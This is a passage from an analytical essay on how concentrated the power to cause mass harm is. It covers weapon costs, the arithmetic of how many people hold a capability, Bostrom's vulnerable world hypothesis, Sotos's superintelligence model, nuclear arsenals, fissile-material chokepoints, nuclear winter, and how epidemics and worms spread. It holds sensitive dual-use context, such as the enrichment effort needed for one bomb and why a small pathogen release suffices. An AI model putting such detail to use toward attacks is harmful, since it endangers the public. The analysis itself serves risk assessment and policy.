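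The $1 figure for biological weapons is even less plausible as a full cost. The experts thought one aircraft could spread a biological agent over up to 100,000 square kilometres, though the area receiving an effective dose might be much smaller. At $1 per square kilometre, the attack would cost $100,000. That might pay for the agent, but not for the aircraft, refrigerated storage, field tests and vaccines for production workers that the experts also thought necessary or desirable.

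In the foreword, UN Secretary-General U Thant took a different view from his experts, quoting his own earlier statement that small laboratories or factories could make these weapons cheaply, quickly and in secret. The two views are compatible if he meant a crude weapon and they meant a dependable arsenal. The experts accepted that any developing country could acquire a limited capability. At best, then, the popular figures rank weapons by the cost of filling one more bomb. They are a poor guide to the cost of becoming able to attack, which limits the number of holders.

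A low price can also spread violence when each act does limited damage. The security scholar Audrey Kurth Cronin argues this in *Power to the People* (2020), with dynamite and the Kalashnikov rifle as examples. Alfred Nobel patented dynamite in 1867 for mining and construction. Dynamite factories spread around the world, anarchist publications promoted its use, and over the next seven decades bombers struck in 52 countries. Cronin found that attacks became more common as the price of dynamite fell.

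The Soviet Union at first kept the Kalashnikov rifle secret, then supplied it to allies and proxy forces around the world. Cronin links its spread to a rise in the success rate of insurgents after 1945. Many of the rifle's users paid little or nothing for it, so its production cost would have been a poor guide to who could get one.

Cronin calls the general pattern "lethal empowerment". She argues that technologies tend to reach violent groups if they are cheap, simple, easy to carry and hide, and useful for many purposes. Such technologies are usually not the most advanced of their day. She contrasts these "open" technologies with "closed" ones that governments restrict access to, such as nuclear weapons.

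The evidence for a causal link is weaker than the evidence for the pattern. Luigi Lonardo, who reviewed Cronin's book, thought it mostly implied how access leads to violence rather than explaining it. Dynamite became cheaper in the same decades in which revolutionary movements grew, so part of the rise in bombings might have happened anyway. Cronin also chose the Kalashnikov because of its exceptional effect on violence. Measuring how often cheap technologies arm violent groups would require also studying the ones those groups ignored.

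### Number of holders

If each of $n$ holders has a yearly probability $p$ of using a technology to attack, the chance that a particular holder does not attack this year is $1-p$. If they decide independently, the chance that none of them attacks is $(1-p)^n$. The chance of at least one attack is therefore

$$1-(1-p)^n$$

| Holders | Yearly chance that each attacks | At least one attack in 1 year | In 10 years | In 50 years |
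|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 in 1,000 | 1% | 9.5% | 39% |
| 100,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 | 9.5% | 63% | 99.3% |
| 1,000,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 | 63% | Over 99.9% | Practically certain |

Each of the 100,000 holders is a thousand times less likely to attack than each of the ten, but the larger group is almost ten times as likely to produce an attack in a given year. When the yearly chance of an attack is small, doubling the number of holders roughly doubles that chance, so its elasticity with respect to the number of holders is about 1. As an attack becomes almost certain, the elasticity falls towards zero, though more holders would still bring more attacks.

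Sales records, licences and professional registers can help count the people who have a capability, but they rarely separate them from people who could soon acquire it. Another approach is to count the people who could afford it. *On the Unimportance of Superintelligence* (Sotos, 2021) does this for a hypothetical project to create a civilisation-ending disease. If the project cost $50 billion, about two dozen people and families could pay for it. At $10 billion the number would be 228, and at $1 billion it would be 2,755. The last tenfold cut in cost raises the number of possible holders twelvefold, which suggests that the number of holders can rise slightly faster than the cost falls. The count leaves out governments and companies, and very few of the people it includes would want to create such a disease.

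The formula assumes that holders act independently, which they often do not. Attackers copy one another, and one attack may provoke another in revenge. If attacks average one every ten years and occur independently, the chance of at least one this year is 9.5 per cent. If they always come in groups of five at the same average rate, the chance drops to 2 per cent, but any year with attacks has at least five. Assuming independence therefore overstates the chance of any attack in a given year and understates how bad the worst years would be.

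One government's weapons can also lower another's $p$ by making it fear retaliation, or raise it by making it fear being attacked first. *Guarding Against Catastrophic Biological Risks* argues that stopping well-funded states from acquiring biological weapons is very difficult, and that making weapons programmes costly and unrewarding would work better. If so, $p$ depends partly on policy, at least for states. An individual who expects to die in the attack will be much harder to deter.

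Uncertainty about $p$ has a similar effect to dependence. Suppose 100,000 holders all have the same yearly chance of attacking, and we think it equally likely that this chance is two in a million or practically zero. The average is still one in a million, but the chance of an attack within 50 years is about 50 per cent, compared with 99.3 per cent in the table, because in the safer case no attack happens however long we wait. Sotos claims that giving every holder the average $p$ produces the most optimistic forecast. That is true when the holders are known to differ from one another, but false when we are unsure about a value they all share.

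Defence lowers the chance that an attempt succeeds. If each holder makes an attempt with yearly probability $a$, and defenders stop a share $d$ of all attempts, the chance of at least one successful attack is

$$1-\bigl(1-a(1-d)\bigr)^n$$

With 100,000 holders and $a$ at one in a million, stopping 90 per cent of attempts cuts the yearly chance from 9.5 per cent to 1 per cent, the same as for ten holders in the first row of the table. To reach that level, defenders would have to stop 99 per cent of attempts with a million holders and 99.9 per cent with ten million.

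The formula also treats every attempt as equally easy to stop. If defenders stop 90 per cent of attempts because they can block nine methods out of ten, attackers who learn which method still works will use it every time. Defence can also cost much more than attack. The UN experts estimated that civil defence against chemical and biological weapons would cost a rich country of 100 to 200 million people more than $15–25 billion, at least a hundred times the cost of the nerve gas plant, and would still not protect everyone.

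### Time to damage and time to respond

Defenders can limit damage only if they act before most of it has happened. For harm that spreads, a simple way to compare the two speeds is to let the damage double every $\tau$ days. After $t$ days it has grown from $D_0$ to

$$D(t)=D_0\,2^{t/\tau}$$

Damage that doubles every three days grows to 1,024 times its initial size in 30 days. Stopping it after 20 days instead of 30 would avoid about 90 per cent of that damage. If the damage doubled only once a month, stopping it ten days earlier would avoid about 20 per cent.

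This measure needs data on how fast harm spreads and on every stage of the response, including the time before anyone notices a problem. Most of the harm can occur in that first stage. The UN experts described a 1960 yellow fever outbreak in a remote part of Ethiopia that killed about 15,000 people, some 8,000 to 9,000 of them before anyone recognised the epidemic.

Measuring response time only up to the first success makes it look too short. Sotos points out that a new vaccine is useful only after people have detected the disease, identified its cause, developed and tested the vaccine, made perhaps billions of doses, and given them to the public. Somebody also has to decide in time to do all this. Drills can measure some of these delays, but people who know a drill is coming are readier than they would be in a real emergency.

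Slow damage is not always easier to stop. People with HIV can infect others for years before they feel ill, so the virus had spread widely before doctors knew it existed. The relevant measure compares the time the harm takes to become irreversible with the time defenders take to finish their response.

### The vulnerable world hypothesis

Bostrom brings several of these measures together in his vulnerable world hypothesis. He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. White balls are beneficial technologies, and grey balls are technologies with mixed effects. A black ball is a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. People cannot put a ball back in the urn, because inventions are hard to forget.

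Bostrom's hypothesis is that if technology keeps developing, people will at some point gain capabilities that make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world leaves the "semi-anarchic default condition". In this condition, states have limited ability to prevent crimes, the world has limited ability to solve global problems together, and people have many different motives, including destructive ones. *Civilizational vulnerabilities*, a forum summary of his paper, gives his threshold for devastation as the death of at least 15 per cent of humanity, or a fall in global GDP of more than half that lasts over a decade.

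Bostrom's "easy nukes" thought experiment, in which glass, metal and a battery are enough to make a nuclear bomb, shows why all three conditions matter. Governments would have no chokepoint to control, and almost anyone could have a bomb. Even if only one person in 100 million set one off each year, there would be about 80 explosions a year in a world of eight billion people.

Bostrom describes four types of vulnerability. He does not use the five measures, but each type depends mainly on one or two of them.

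| Type | Bostrom's example | Measure it depends on |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | "Easy nukes": individuals or small groups can cause mass destruction | Smallest sufficient group, and cost and scarce inputs |
| 2a | "Safe first strike": powerful states gain by attacking first | Time to damage against time to respond |
| 2b | "Worse global warming": a great many slightly harmful acts add up to devastation | Number of holders |
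| 0 | "Surprising strangelets": a technology has a hidden danger that nobody intended | Damage per act |

A first strike is attractive if it can destroy the enemy's weapons before the enemy can use them. Missiles that would survive the attack make a first strike much less tempting, even though they add to the number of weapons. Type 0 is named after strangelets, a hypothetical form of matter that some people feared a physics experiment might create. Before the first atomic test, physicists calculated whether the explosion could ignite the atmosphere. They concluded that it was unreasonable to expect this, but that the question deserved more work. If they had been wrong, it would not have mattered that only one country had the bomb.

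Critics object that the urn makes disaster seem inevitable. People don't draw inventions at random, since they choose what to research and fund. A ball's colour also depends on which balls came out before it. For example, a new pathogen is much less dangerous in a world that can make and distribute a vaccine within weeks. Bostrom accepts that people can influence the order, and he recommends speeding up protective technologies while delaying dangerous ones. This influence weakens the argument from repeated draws, but defeats it only if people can recognise a black ball in advance and all agree to leave it alone.

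The hypothesis is also nearly impossible to refute. It sets no date, so another safe century would not show that the urn contains no black ball. Aeon's *None of our technologies has managed to destroy humanity yet* leaves open whether the hypothesis is true and defends it mainly as a way to bring important considerations to light, though it adds that being confident the hypothesis is false would be unreasonable. That is a fair defence of the hypothesis as a tool for thinking, but it doesn't estimate how likely a black ball is, which anyone choosing a policy would want to know.

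Most of the public criticism concerns Bostrom's suggestion that, in an extreme case, survival might require surveillance of everyone. The journalist Kelsey Piper argued that surveillance would not fix selective law enforcement or stop governments from criminalizing legitimate conduct. The economist Robin Hanson worried that stronger global government could become a single point of failure. Bostrom warns against firm policy conclusions before further analysis. Measuring the concentration of leverage helps in judging how much surveillance a threat might call for. If an attack needs a scarce material, inspectors can track the material and leave most people alone. They would have to watch everyone only if small groups could do vast harm with ordinary goods, and the power to watch everyone would itself give a few officials enormous leverage.

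Some critics doubt that many people want to cause mass death. *Synthetic Biology and Biosecurity* lists the belief that terrorists want biological weapons for mass-casualty attacks among the "myths" of the field, and finds that policymakers have treated the threat as imminent without much analysis of who the attackers would be. Bostrom replies that a large enough population will include a few people who do want to cause mass death. But an attacker needs the ability as well as the wish. If people who want to kill millions seldom have the patience or skill to complete a long project, the fraction of people with the capability who would attack could be far smaller than the fraction of the public who would like to. Technology removes this protection as it makes the project easier.

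### Sotos's case against worrying about superintelligence

Sotos built his model to help explain why astronomers have found no signs of other civilisations. He wondered whether civilisations tend to destroy themselves with biotechnology soon after they develop it. He applies the formula for many holders year after year, and assumes that the first attack ends civilisation. The chance of surviving for $y$ years is then $(1-p)^{ny}$, and the median lifetime, the time by which there is an even chance of collapse, is approximately

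$$y_{50}\approx\frac{0.7}{np}$$

A median time to collapse of at least a thousand years therefore requires $np$ to be at most 0.0007. With two holders, each can have a yearly chance of at most 0.035 per cent. With 10,000 holders, each with a yearly chance of one in ten million, the median is about 700 years, but collapse has a one per cent chance of happening within the first ten.

To suggest how large $n$ might become, Sotos searched PubMed, a database of medical research, for articles on genetic techniques published from 2008 to 2015. He found about 1.56 million author names, of which roughly 180,000 appeared on five or more articles. If each of those 180,000 people had a one-in-a-million chance of ending civilisation each year, civilisation's median lifetime would be less than four years.

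In his later paper, Sotos adds a superintelligence to the same model. He argues that an intelligence cut off from the world is harmless, so the danger comes from the weapons and other systems it can control. People already control many of these systems, so a superintelligence would be just one more holder. He expects some people to misuse biotechnology with the help of "savant" software, which greatly outperforms humans at only one or a few tasks.

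If 3,000 molecular biologists can each end civilisation, and each has a one-in-a-million chance of doing so in any year, civilisation's median remaining lifetime is 231 years. Adding a superintelligence with the same yearly chance shortens it by 28 days. If there are already 30,000 such biologists, the median is 23 years, and adding the superintelligence shortens it by less than seven hours. The reduction is roughly inversely proportional to the square of the number of actors who can already end civilisation.

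Sotos also considers a much more dangerous superintelligence, with a 5 per cent chance of ending civilisation each year, which adds as much risk as 50,000 biologists. He thinks the world will probably have that many capable people before it has such a machine. In his example of 3,000 biologists, however, this superintelligence would cut the median lifetime from 231 years to about 13. His conclusion therefore holds only if very many people hold the technology, or if a superintelligence is no more likely to attack than a typical biologist.

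He adds that a superintelligence can't add much risk if people are already almost certain to destroy civilisation. If the biologists alone gave a 99 per cent chance of collapse within 20 years, nothing else could add more than one percentage point. The arithmetic is right, but it depends on counting the biologists first. A superintelligence with a 5 per cent chance of causing collapse each year would, on its own, have a 64 per cent chance of doing so over the same 20 years. If we counted it first, the biologists would add only about 36 points. If governments removed all the danger from biologists, the 64 per cent chance would remain, so a threat that adds little to the total today may still be worth reducing.

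The least reliable input is $p$, which Sotos assumes rather than measures. The median lifetime is inversely proportional to $p$, so lowering $p$ from one in a million to one in a billion would raise the lifetime from four years to almost four thousand. The publication count is also a weak proxy for $n$. Writing five articles on genetic techniques doesn't show that someone can design, make and spread a dangerous organism, and Sotos says that the number of people engineering artificial organisms is certainly far smaller than 180,000. If 180,000 people had each had a one in a million chance per year of ending civilisation since 2015, it would have had only about a 14 per cent chance of lasting until 2026.

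The result also depends on the assumption that the first attack is always fatal. Sotos generalised an earlier model by Cooper, in which each of ten billion people has a one in ten million chance each year of releasing an agent that kills about half the population. That implies roughly a thousand attacks a year at first, but the population takes 8,000 years on average to fall below 4,000, because fewer people remain to launch attacks as others die. Civilisation would collapse long before then, so the two models differ less than their lifetimes suggest. But an early attack that killed far fewer people could lead governments to restrict the technology and improve their defences, which would change both $n$ and $p$.

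In the model, the difference between a superintelligence and savant software matters less than Sotos's title implies. Software that gave 50,000 more people the ability to end civilisation, each with a one-in-a-million chance of using it in a given year, would add the same danger as his murderous superintelligence. Governments could respond to the software by controlling access to it or to laboratory supplies, but for the superintelligence they would also need some way to control the machine.

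## How concentrated is the leverage of nuclear weapons?

On 6 August 1945, an American aircrew dropped a bomb on Hiroshima that released as much energy as about 15,000 tons of TNT (15 kilotons). It had killed between 70,000 and 140,000 people by the end of the year. Three days later, a bomb of about 21 kilotons killed perhaps 40,000 to 70,000 in Nagasaki, where hills shielded part of the city. The larger bomb killed fewer people, so the damage per act depends on the target as well as the energy released.

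### From one bomb to an arsenal

Large bombs waste much of their energy. A blast spreads upwards as well as outwards, while a city is nearly flat. The distance at which a blast can knock down a given building grows with the cube root of the yield, and the area within that distance grows with its square. Analysts therefore compare arsenals by their equivalent megatonnage. For $N$ weapons that each have a yield of $Y$ megatons, it is

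$$\text{EMT}=N\,Y^{2/3}$$

One one-megaton weapon counts as 1. Ten weapons of 100 kilotons have the same total yield but count as $10\times 0.1^{2/3}$, or about 2.15, so they can flatten more than twice the area. This is one reason the United States and the Soviet Union replaced many of their largest bombs with missiles that carry several smaller warheads. The measure covers only blast. Heat weakens more slowly with distance, so in clear weather the area a weapon can set alight grows almost in proportion to its yield.

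In the 1960s Robert McNamara, the US defense secretary, wanted to limit how many weapons the armed forces could request. He based the limit on "assured destruction", the ability to destroy a given share of Soviet society even after a surprise attack on the United States. In the mid-1960s he set this share at a quarter to a third of the population and two-thirds of industry. By 1968 he had lowered it to between a fifth and a quarter of the population and half of industry. His department estimated what different attacks would do.

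| One-megaton equivalents delivered | Soviet deaths (millions) | Share of population | Share of industry destroyed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 37 | 15% | 59% |
| 200 | 52 | 21% | 72% |
| 400 | 74 | 30% | 76% |
| 800 | 96 | 39% | 77% |
| 1,600 | 116 | 47% | 77% |

Deaths rise much more slowly than the size of the attack, because the first weapons hit the biggest cities. The elasticity of deaths with respect to attack size is 0.5 between 100 and 400 equivalents, and about 0.3 between 400 and 1,600. McNamara saw little reason to pay for more weapons once the curve flattens, so his standard reflected budgets as well as a guess about what would deter Soviet leaders.

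The United States could still meet it. Kristensen and Korda (2026), in *World nuclear forces*, a chapter in the yearbook of the Stockholm peace research institute SIPRI, estimate that the country has about 400 warheads on land-based missiles and 970 on submarines. If the submarines carry each type of warhead in the same proportion as the stockpile, these warheads total about 450 equivalent megatons, not counting those on bombers. But McNamara's figures count only weapons that reach their targets, and some of these would be destroyed in a first strike or otherwise fail to arrive.

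### The dispute over nuclear winter

McNamara's analysts did not count people who might starve far from any explosion. In the 1980s scientists warned that soot from burning cities could rise into the stratosphere, too high for rain to wash it out. The soot would block sunlight for years and cool the whole planet, an effect they called nuclear winter.

In 2022, climate scientists at Rutgers University and their collaborators used models of the climate, crops and fisheries to estimate how many people would go without food. The table gives three of their scenarios.

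| War | Weapons | Soot (million tonnes) | Deaths from the explosions | People without food after two years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| India and Pakistan, smallest | 100 of 15 kilotons | 5 | 27 million | 255 million |
| India and Pakistan, largest | 500 of 100 kilotons | 47 | 164 million | 2.5 billion |
| United States, its allies and Russia | 4,400 of 100 kilotons | 150 | 360 million | 5.3 billion |

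In the last scenario, the world's cropland cools by almost 15°C at the worst point, and the main crops yield about 90 per cent fewer calories three to four years after the war. Famine kills roughly ten to fifteen times as many people as the explosions, and most of the victims live in countries that no bomb hits.

The figure of about five billion depends on what people do as well as on the weather. The modellers assumed that international food trade stops, people eat all stored food in the first year, farmers don't switch to hardier crops, and half the grain now fed to livestock goes to people instead. Under these assumptions, 47 million tonnes of soot would starve 2.5 billion people, but the surviving harvest could feed everyone if people ate all the crops now fed to animals, wasted nothing and shared the food equally. With 150 million tonnes, the harvest would be too small to feed everyone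 even then. The estimates also leave out radioactive fallout and shortages of fuel and fertilizer, which would make the famine worse.

The main scientific dispute is about how much soot would reach the stratosphere. In *Climate impact of a regional nuclear weapons exchange*, Reisner and colleagues (2018) at Los Alamos National Laboratory modelled a war between India and Pakistan. They found that most of the soot would stay low enough for the weather to remove it, so there would be no large global cooling. *The Impact of a Regional Nuclear Conflict between India and Pakistan* (2020) compares this work with that of scientists at Rutgers and two other American institutions, who predicted that such a war would cause a nuclear winter. It traces the disagreement to different assumptions about the source of the soot and the kind of fire that follows the explosion.

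The kind of fire matters because a firestorm burns a whole district at once and draws air in from all sides, which sends smoke up more forcefully than a fire that moves through a city with the wind. The Rutgers scientists complained that the Los Alamos team had not modelled a firestorm. They said the team had simulated a suburb with too little to burn, in winds that were too strong, and had stopped the simulation after 40 minutes. In *Reply to Comment by Robock et al*, the Los Alamos team answered that it had now tried a range of fuel loads, and that its surface winds of 2.4 metres per second were weak enough for a firestorm.

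The Los Alamos team was less sure about moisture, which its model left out, and accepted that this needed more work. Water vapour releases heat when it condenses, which lifts the smoke further. Later simulations of firestorm plumes suggest that moisture makes a very large difference, and that a relative humidity of about 50 per cent is enough for soot to reach the stratosphere. However, water can also wash soot out of the plume as rain. The National Academies' *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (2025), a review requested by Congress, lists this removal among the major unknowns.

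Both sides cite forest fires as evidence. Smoke from huge fires in Canada in 2017 and Australia in 2019–20 rose into the stratosphere, where sunlight heated it and made it rise further. The Rutgers scientists take this as support for their models. Reisner and his colleagues point out that such fires have had little lasting effect on the climate. Both observations do little to resolve the disagreement, because these fires put at most 0.02 million tonnes of soot into the stratosphere, 1/250 of the amount in the smallest war in the table.

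The National Academies did no modelling of their own and did not choose between the two groups. They warn that the urban fires of the 1940s may be a poor guide to modern cities, which are built from different materials, and that little is known about how rubble burns. They also think countries are more likely to use about half their arsenals than all of them, and their own large scenario has 2,000 warheads. The Rutgers scenario has 4,400, more than all nine nuclear states now have deployed. But the Rutgers scientists get 47 million tonnes of soot from only 500 weapons, so the amount of soot each burning city sends into the stratosphere matters more than the exact number of warheads.

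According to Exchange Monitor's *NNSA and National Academies roll out study on enviro effects*, the committee wants researchers to focus less on extreme cases and more on the range of possible outcomes. That is good advice for estimating expected harm, but the damage ceiling is by definition an extreme case. Five billion deaths is a plausible ceiling, though it depends on unresolved questions about fire and rain. Nuclear war could kill hundreds of millions of people even without a nuclear winter.

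### Nine holders

Only nine states have nuclear weapons. The figures below are Kristensen and Korda's estimates for January 2026. A deployed warhead is one on a missile or at a base with operational forces.

| State | First test | Usable warheads | Of which deployed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Russia | 1949 | 4,400 | 1,796 |
| United States | 1945 | 3,700 | 1,770 |
| China | 1964 | 620 | 34 |
| France | 1960 | 290 | 280 |
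| United Kingdom | 1952 | 225 | 120 |
| India | 1974 | 190 | 12 |
| Pakistan | 1998 | 170 | None |
| Israel | No confirmed test | 90 | None |
| North Korea | 2006 | 60 | None |
| **Total** | | **9,745** | **4,012** |

Russia, the United States and France have another 2,442 retired warheads to dismantle, which brings the world total to 12,187. The same researchers' count for the Federation of American Scientists (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2026) has the same total but 100 fewer deployed warheads. Outsiders have to estimate these numbers, which became harder in February 2026, when the last treaty that required the United States and Russia to exchange data on their long-range weapons expired.

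The number of nuclear warheads is a poor measure of how many states hold them. The world had more than 70,000 warheads in the mid-1980s, according to L'Orient Today's *Monitor sees concerning rise in deployed nuclear weapons* (2026). The total has since fallen by more than four-fifths, while Pakistan and North Korea have tested their first bombs. The number of holders can also fall. South Africa secretly built six bombs and dismantled them before it joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1991.

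A country must also control nuclear weapons to count as an independent holder. The United States keeps about 100 to 120 bombs at air bases in Europe, some of them for allied pilots to drop in a war, but American personnel have custody of the bombs, so the host countries do not qualify.

### Why fissile material is a chokepoint

Designing a simple bomb is much easier than obtaining the material for it. The scientists at Los Alamos were so confident in the design of the Hiroshima bomb that they never tested it before its use. The Manhattan Project spent roughly four-fifths of its budget of about two billion dollars on factories to produce enriched uranium and plutonium.

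Highly enriched uranium and plutonium are the two common fissile materials, which can sustain the chain reaction in a nuclear explosion. Natural uranium contains only about 0.7 per cent uranium-235, the kind a bomb needs, and weapon designers usually want more than 90 per cent. Uranium-235 is chemically the same as the more common uranium-238 and only about one per cent lighter, so separating them takes long chains of fast-spinning centrifuges. Plutonium forms inside reactors, and workers must then extract it chemically from intensely radioactive spent fuel. Either route requires large plants and specialised equipment, which are hard to buy or build without other governments noticing.

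In an appendix to Kristensen and Korda's chapter, the International Panel on Fissile Materials estimates that the world had 1,240 tonnes of highly enriched uranium and 565 tonnes of separated plutonium in 2025. The International Atomic Energy Agency treats 25 kilograms of uranium-235 as roughly enough for one bomb. Nearly all the stock belongs to a few governments that guard it closely, so a private group would have to steal the material or persuade a government to supply it.

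The chokepoint is much weaker against governments, because any state that can enrich uranium for power stations can also enrich it for bombs. Producing 25 kilograms of weapon-grade uranium-235 takes about 5,400 separative work units, the standard measure of enrichment effort. Brazil's small civilian plant at Resende has a capacity of 50,000 to 60,000 units a year, enough in principle for about ten bombs a year. The large Dutch plant at Almelo could produce enough for more than 900. Both governments have chosen not to make weapons, and that choice is backed by treaties and by inspectors who would probably notice if operators rearranged the centrifuges.

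Inspectors can also lose access. In May 2025 Iran had 408.6 kilograms of uranium enriched up to 60 per cent, which contains at most 245 kilograms of uranium-235, or nearly ten times the inspectors' threshold. Israel and the United States attacked Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025 and again in early 2026. The appendix describes the material as "unsafeguarded" as of March 2026. Destroying a plant can reduce a country's ability to make more material, but it can also make the location of the existing material less certain.

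New reactors could also make the chokepoint harder to police, because some designs need uranium enriched to between 5 and 20 per cent, more than most reactors use today. The International Atomic Energy Agency treats uranium as directly usable in weapons from 20 per cent, but some studies have concluded that a practical bomb is possible above 10 per cent.

### One person's order

The US president alone can order a nuclear attack. No law requires the agreement of Congress, the defense secretary or any general. President Truman claimed this authority after the Second World War partly to keep the decision out of military hands, and fast missiles later gave his successors another reason to retain it.

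The president cannot launch anything personally, however. He would normally consult advisers first, then identify himself to officers at the Pentagon or another command post by reading a code from a card. They would turn his decision into a coded order and send it to the crews, who would check it against codes of their own and launch. A large attack therefore requires one person to decide and at least a few dozen to comply.

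The people who must carry out a launch order are a weaker check than their number suggests. Five two-officer crews in underground posts control each squadron of land-based missiles, and any two crews can launch all its missiles. Suppose each crew independently has a 50 per cent chance of refusing an order. The launch would fail only if at least four crews refused, which has a probability of about 19 per cent. The military also selects and trains crews to obey. In the 1970s the Air Force discharged Harold Hering, a major training to launch missiles, after he asked how he could know that an order came from a sane president.

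Officers have a duty to refuse an illegal order. Robert Kehler, a former commander of American nuclear forces, told a Senate committee in 2017 that he would have refused to proceed with one, but that he did not know exactly what would have happened next. A crew underground would find it very hard to judge whether an order was legal because it would know almost nothing about the reasons for it.

A submarine concentrates destructive power even further. An American missile submarine has a crew of about 150 and can carry 20 missiles with an average of four or five warheads each. Ninety warheads in the same mix as the stockpile have a combined yield of about 25 equivalent megatons, enough to flatten around 400 times the area a 15-kiloton bomb would, if none of the blasts overlap. The crew needs codes from outside the submarine to launch, which makes a mutiny or a rogue captain much less dangerous.

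Other countries divide the authority differently. Pakistan, for example, gives the decision to a committee of civilian and military leaders. Sotos counts two people, the American and Russian presidents. That is a fair count of who can start the largest war, although neither president could carry it out alone.

### Minutes to decide

A land-based missile takes about 30 minutes to fly between Russia and the United States, and a missile from a submarine near the coast could arrive in 10 to 15 minutes. No country can evacuate its cities in that time, and the few dozen American interceptors that can hit long-range missiles were designed to stop a small attack by a country such as North Korea. Once a large attack is under way, a government can do little to limit the damage from the explosions.

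The attacked government's most urgent decision would be whether to launch on warning, which means firing back before its own missiles are destroyed. Sensors have to detect the attack, officers have to assess it, and crews need several minutes to launch. These steps use up much of the incoming missiles' flight time, so an American president might have less than ten minutes to decide.

China seems to be moving towards the same policy. Kristensen and Korda report that the US Department of Defense believes Chinese satellites can detect a missile within 90 seconds of launch and alert a command centre within three to four minutes. Ground radars would then confirm the attack, as American and Russian procedures also require. Waiting for a second, independent sensor guards against false alarms but leaves less time to think. Russia and the United States hold nearly all of the 2,100 to 2,200 warheads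 that Kristensen and Korda estimate are on high alert.

Land-based missiles create pressure to launch early, because an enemy knows where they are. Leaders can avoid this pressure if they know that enough of their weapons would survive an attack. Submarines at sea are very hard to find, so a president who trusts them can wait until the first explosions confirm that an attack is real.

More time can lead to a better decision. During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, American officials argued for days over how to respond to the Soviet missiles. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) cites Robert Kennedy's judgement that if they had been forced to decide within 24 hours, they would have taken a very different and much riskier course.

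The famine after a nuclear war would develop much more slowly than the war itself. Governments would have months to ration food, slaughter livestock and plant different crops. So the famine, which could cause the largest part of the damage, would also leave the most time to respond, provided that enough governments and transport networks still worked.

### Eighty-one years without a nuclear war

Fear of nuclear retaliation can't explain all of governments' restraint since 1945. The United States did not use nuclear weapons in Vietnam, and the Soviet Union did not use them in Afghanistan, although their opponents had none. This record is good evidence that governments treat nuclear weapons differently from other weapons, but it sets only a loose upper limit on the yearly risk of nuclear war.

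| Constant yearly risk of nuclear war | Chance of 81 years without one |
|---|---|
| 0.1% | 92% |
| 1% | 44% |
| 2% | 19% |
| 3.4% | 6% |
| 10% | 0.02% |

The record since 1945 practically rules out a risk of 10 per cent a year. A risk of 2 per cent fits the record less well than one of 0.1 per cent, but we could easily have been lucky. If we had thought these two values equally likely in 1945, the peaceful decades since would leave a 17 per cent probability that the higher one is right.

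Near misses seem to offer more information than wars, since there have been more of them. In 1962, by the usual account, a Soviet submarine captain near Cuba wrongly believed that war had begun and wanted to fire a nuclear torpedo, but a fellow officer, Vasily Arkhipov, talked him out of it. In 1979, American warning screens showed a massive Soviet attack because someone had fed a training exercise into the live system. In 1983, a Soviet satellite system reported five American missiles, and the duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, decided it was a false alarm, partly because a real attack would have involved many more.

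Optimists point out that in each of these cases somebody caught the error, as the system's designers intended. In 1979, for example, officers checked other sensors and found no sign of an attack. Pessimists reply that Arkhipov happened to be aboard that submarine and that another officer in Petrov's place might have reported an attack.

Counting near misses doesn't settle the argument, because we don't know how close each one came to nuclear war. Suppose there have been ten serious near misses in 81 years. If each had a one per cent chance of leading to nuclear war, the yearly risk from them was about 0.12 per cent, and there was a 90 per cent chance that none would. If each had a 20 per cent chance, the yearly risk was about 2.5 per cent, and there was still an 11 per cent chance that none would lead to war. We can only guess at the number of near misses and the danger of each, because governments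 keep many incidents secret.

The risk has probably not been constant either. It must have been higher during the Cuban missile crisis than in most years since, and an average over the whole period mixes decades with different arsenals, leaders and warning systems. Even an exact average would not give us the risk in 2026, when the United States and Russia have no treaty limiting their long-range weapons and China is adding to its arsenal.

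## How do engineered pathogens and self-spreading software compare?

A contagious pathogen multiplies in the people it infects, and a computer worm, a program that spreads from machine to machine by itself, makes new copies on every computer it reaches. In both cases the attacker supplies only the first copies, so the input can stay very small while the harm grows. A nuclear warhead, by contrast, explodes only once, so a government that wants to destroy ten cities needs at least ten warheads.

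### Why a small release is enough

Suppose the number of infected people or machines doubles every $\tau$. Growing from $n$ infections to $N$ then takes a time of

$$t=\tau\log_2\frac{N}{n}$$

*The Spread of the Sapphire/Slammer Worm* (Moore, Paxson and colleagues, 2003) reports that the number of machines infected by the Slammer worm in January 2003 doubled every 8.5 seconds at first and reached at least 75,000. At that initial rate, growing from one machine to 75,000 takes about 16 doublings, or 138 seconds, and growing from 1,000 to 75,000 takes 53 seconds. An attacker who started with 1,000 infected machines instead of one would have reached the same total 85 seconds sooner.

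Diseases follow the same arithmetic more slowly. If cases double every three days, a release a thousand times as large puts the epidemic about 30 days ahead. That month could matter a great deal to people developing a treatment, but it barely changes how many people eventually fall ill. In the simplest epidemic model, everyone is equally likely to meet everyone else and nobody changes their behaviour. Let $R$ be the number of people each case infects when nobody is immune. The share of the population that eventually catches the disease, $z$, then satisfies

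$$z=1-e^{-Rz}$$

The size of the release does not appear in this equation, which holds whenever the release is small compared with the population. In a city of ten million with an $R$ of 2, about eight million people eventually catch the disease. Starting with 10,000 cases instead of ten adds only about 3,400 people to the total. The starting number matters more early on, when a small outbreak can die out by chance.

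The damage is limited by the number of people or machines that can still be infected. If each case would infect two others but half the population is immune, each case leads to only one more on average, and the outbreak stops growing. In general, growth stops when the immune share reaches $1-1/R$, where $R$ is the average number of new cases each case would cause if none of the population were immune.

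| People infected by each case ($R$) | Immune share that stops growth | Share eventually infected if nobody starts immune |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 33% | 58% |
| 2 | 50% | 80% |
| 3 | 67% | 94% |

Isolation lowers $R$ itself. If $R$ is 3, preventing two-thirds of the contacts that spread the disease has the same effect as making two-thirds of the population immune. Real epidemics usually infect fewer people than the last column implies, because frightened people stay at home.

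A patch is an update that repairs the flaw a worm exploits, making the computer immune to attack through that flaw. Disconnecting infected machines is a form of isolation. A worm also runs out of targets, because it can infect only machines with a flaw it was written to use. The Slammer worm slowed down because it ran out of targets and because its own traffic clogged the network (Moore, Paxson and colleagues, *Inside the Slammer Worm*, 2003).

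### A biological attack on a city

Some biological weapons could kill enormous numbers of people without spreading from person to person. The US Office of Technology Assessment's *Proliferation of Weapons of Mass Destruction* (1993), a study for Congress, compares nuclear, chemical and biological attacks on a city with 3,000 to 10,000 unprotected people per square kilometre.

| Attack | Estimated deaths |
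|---|---|
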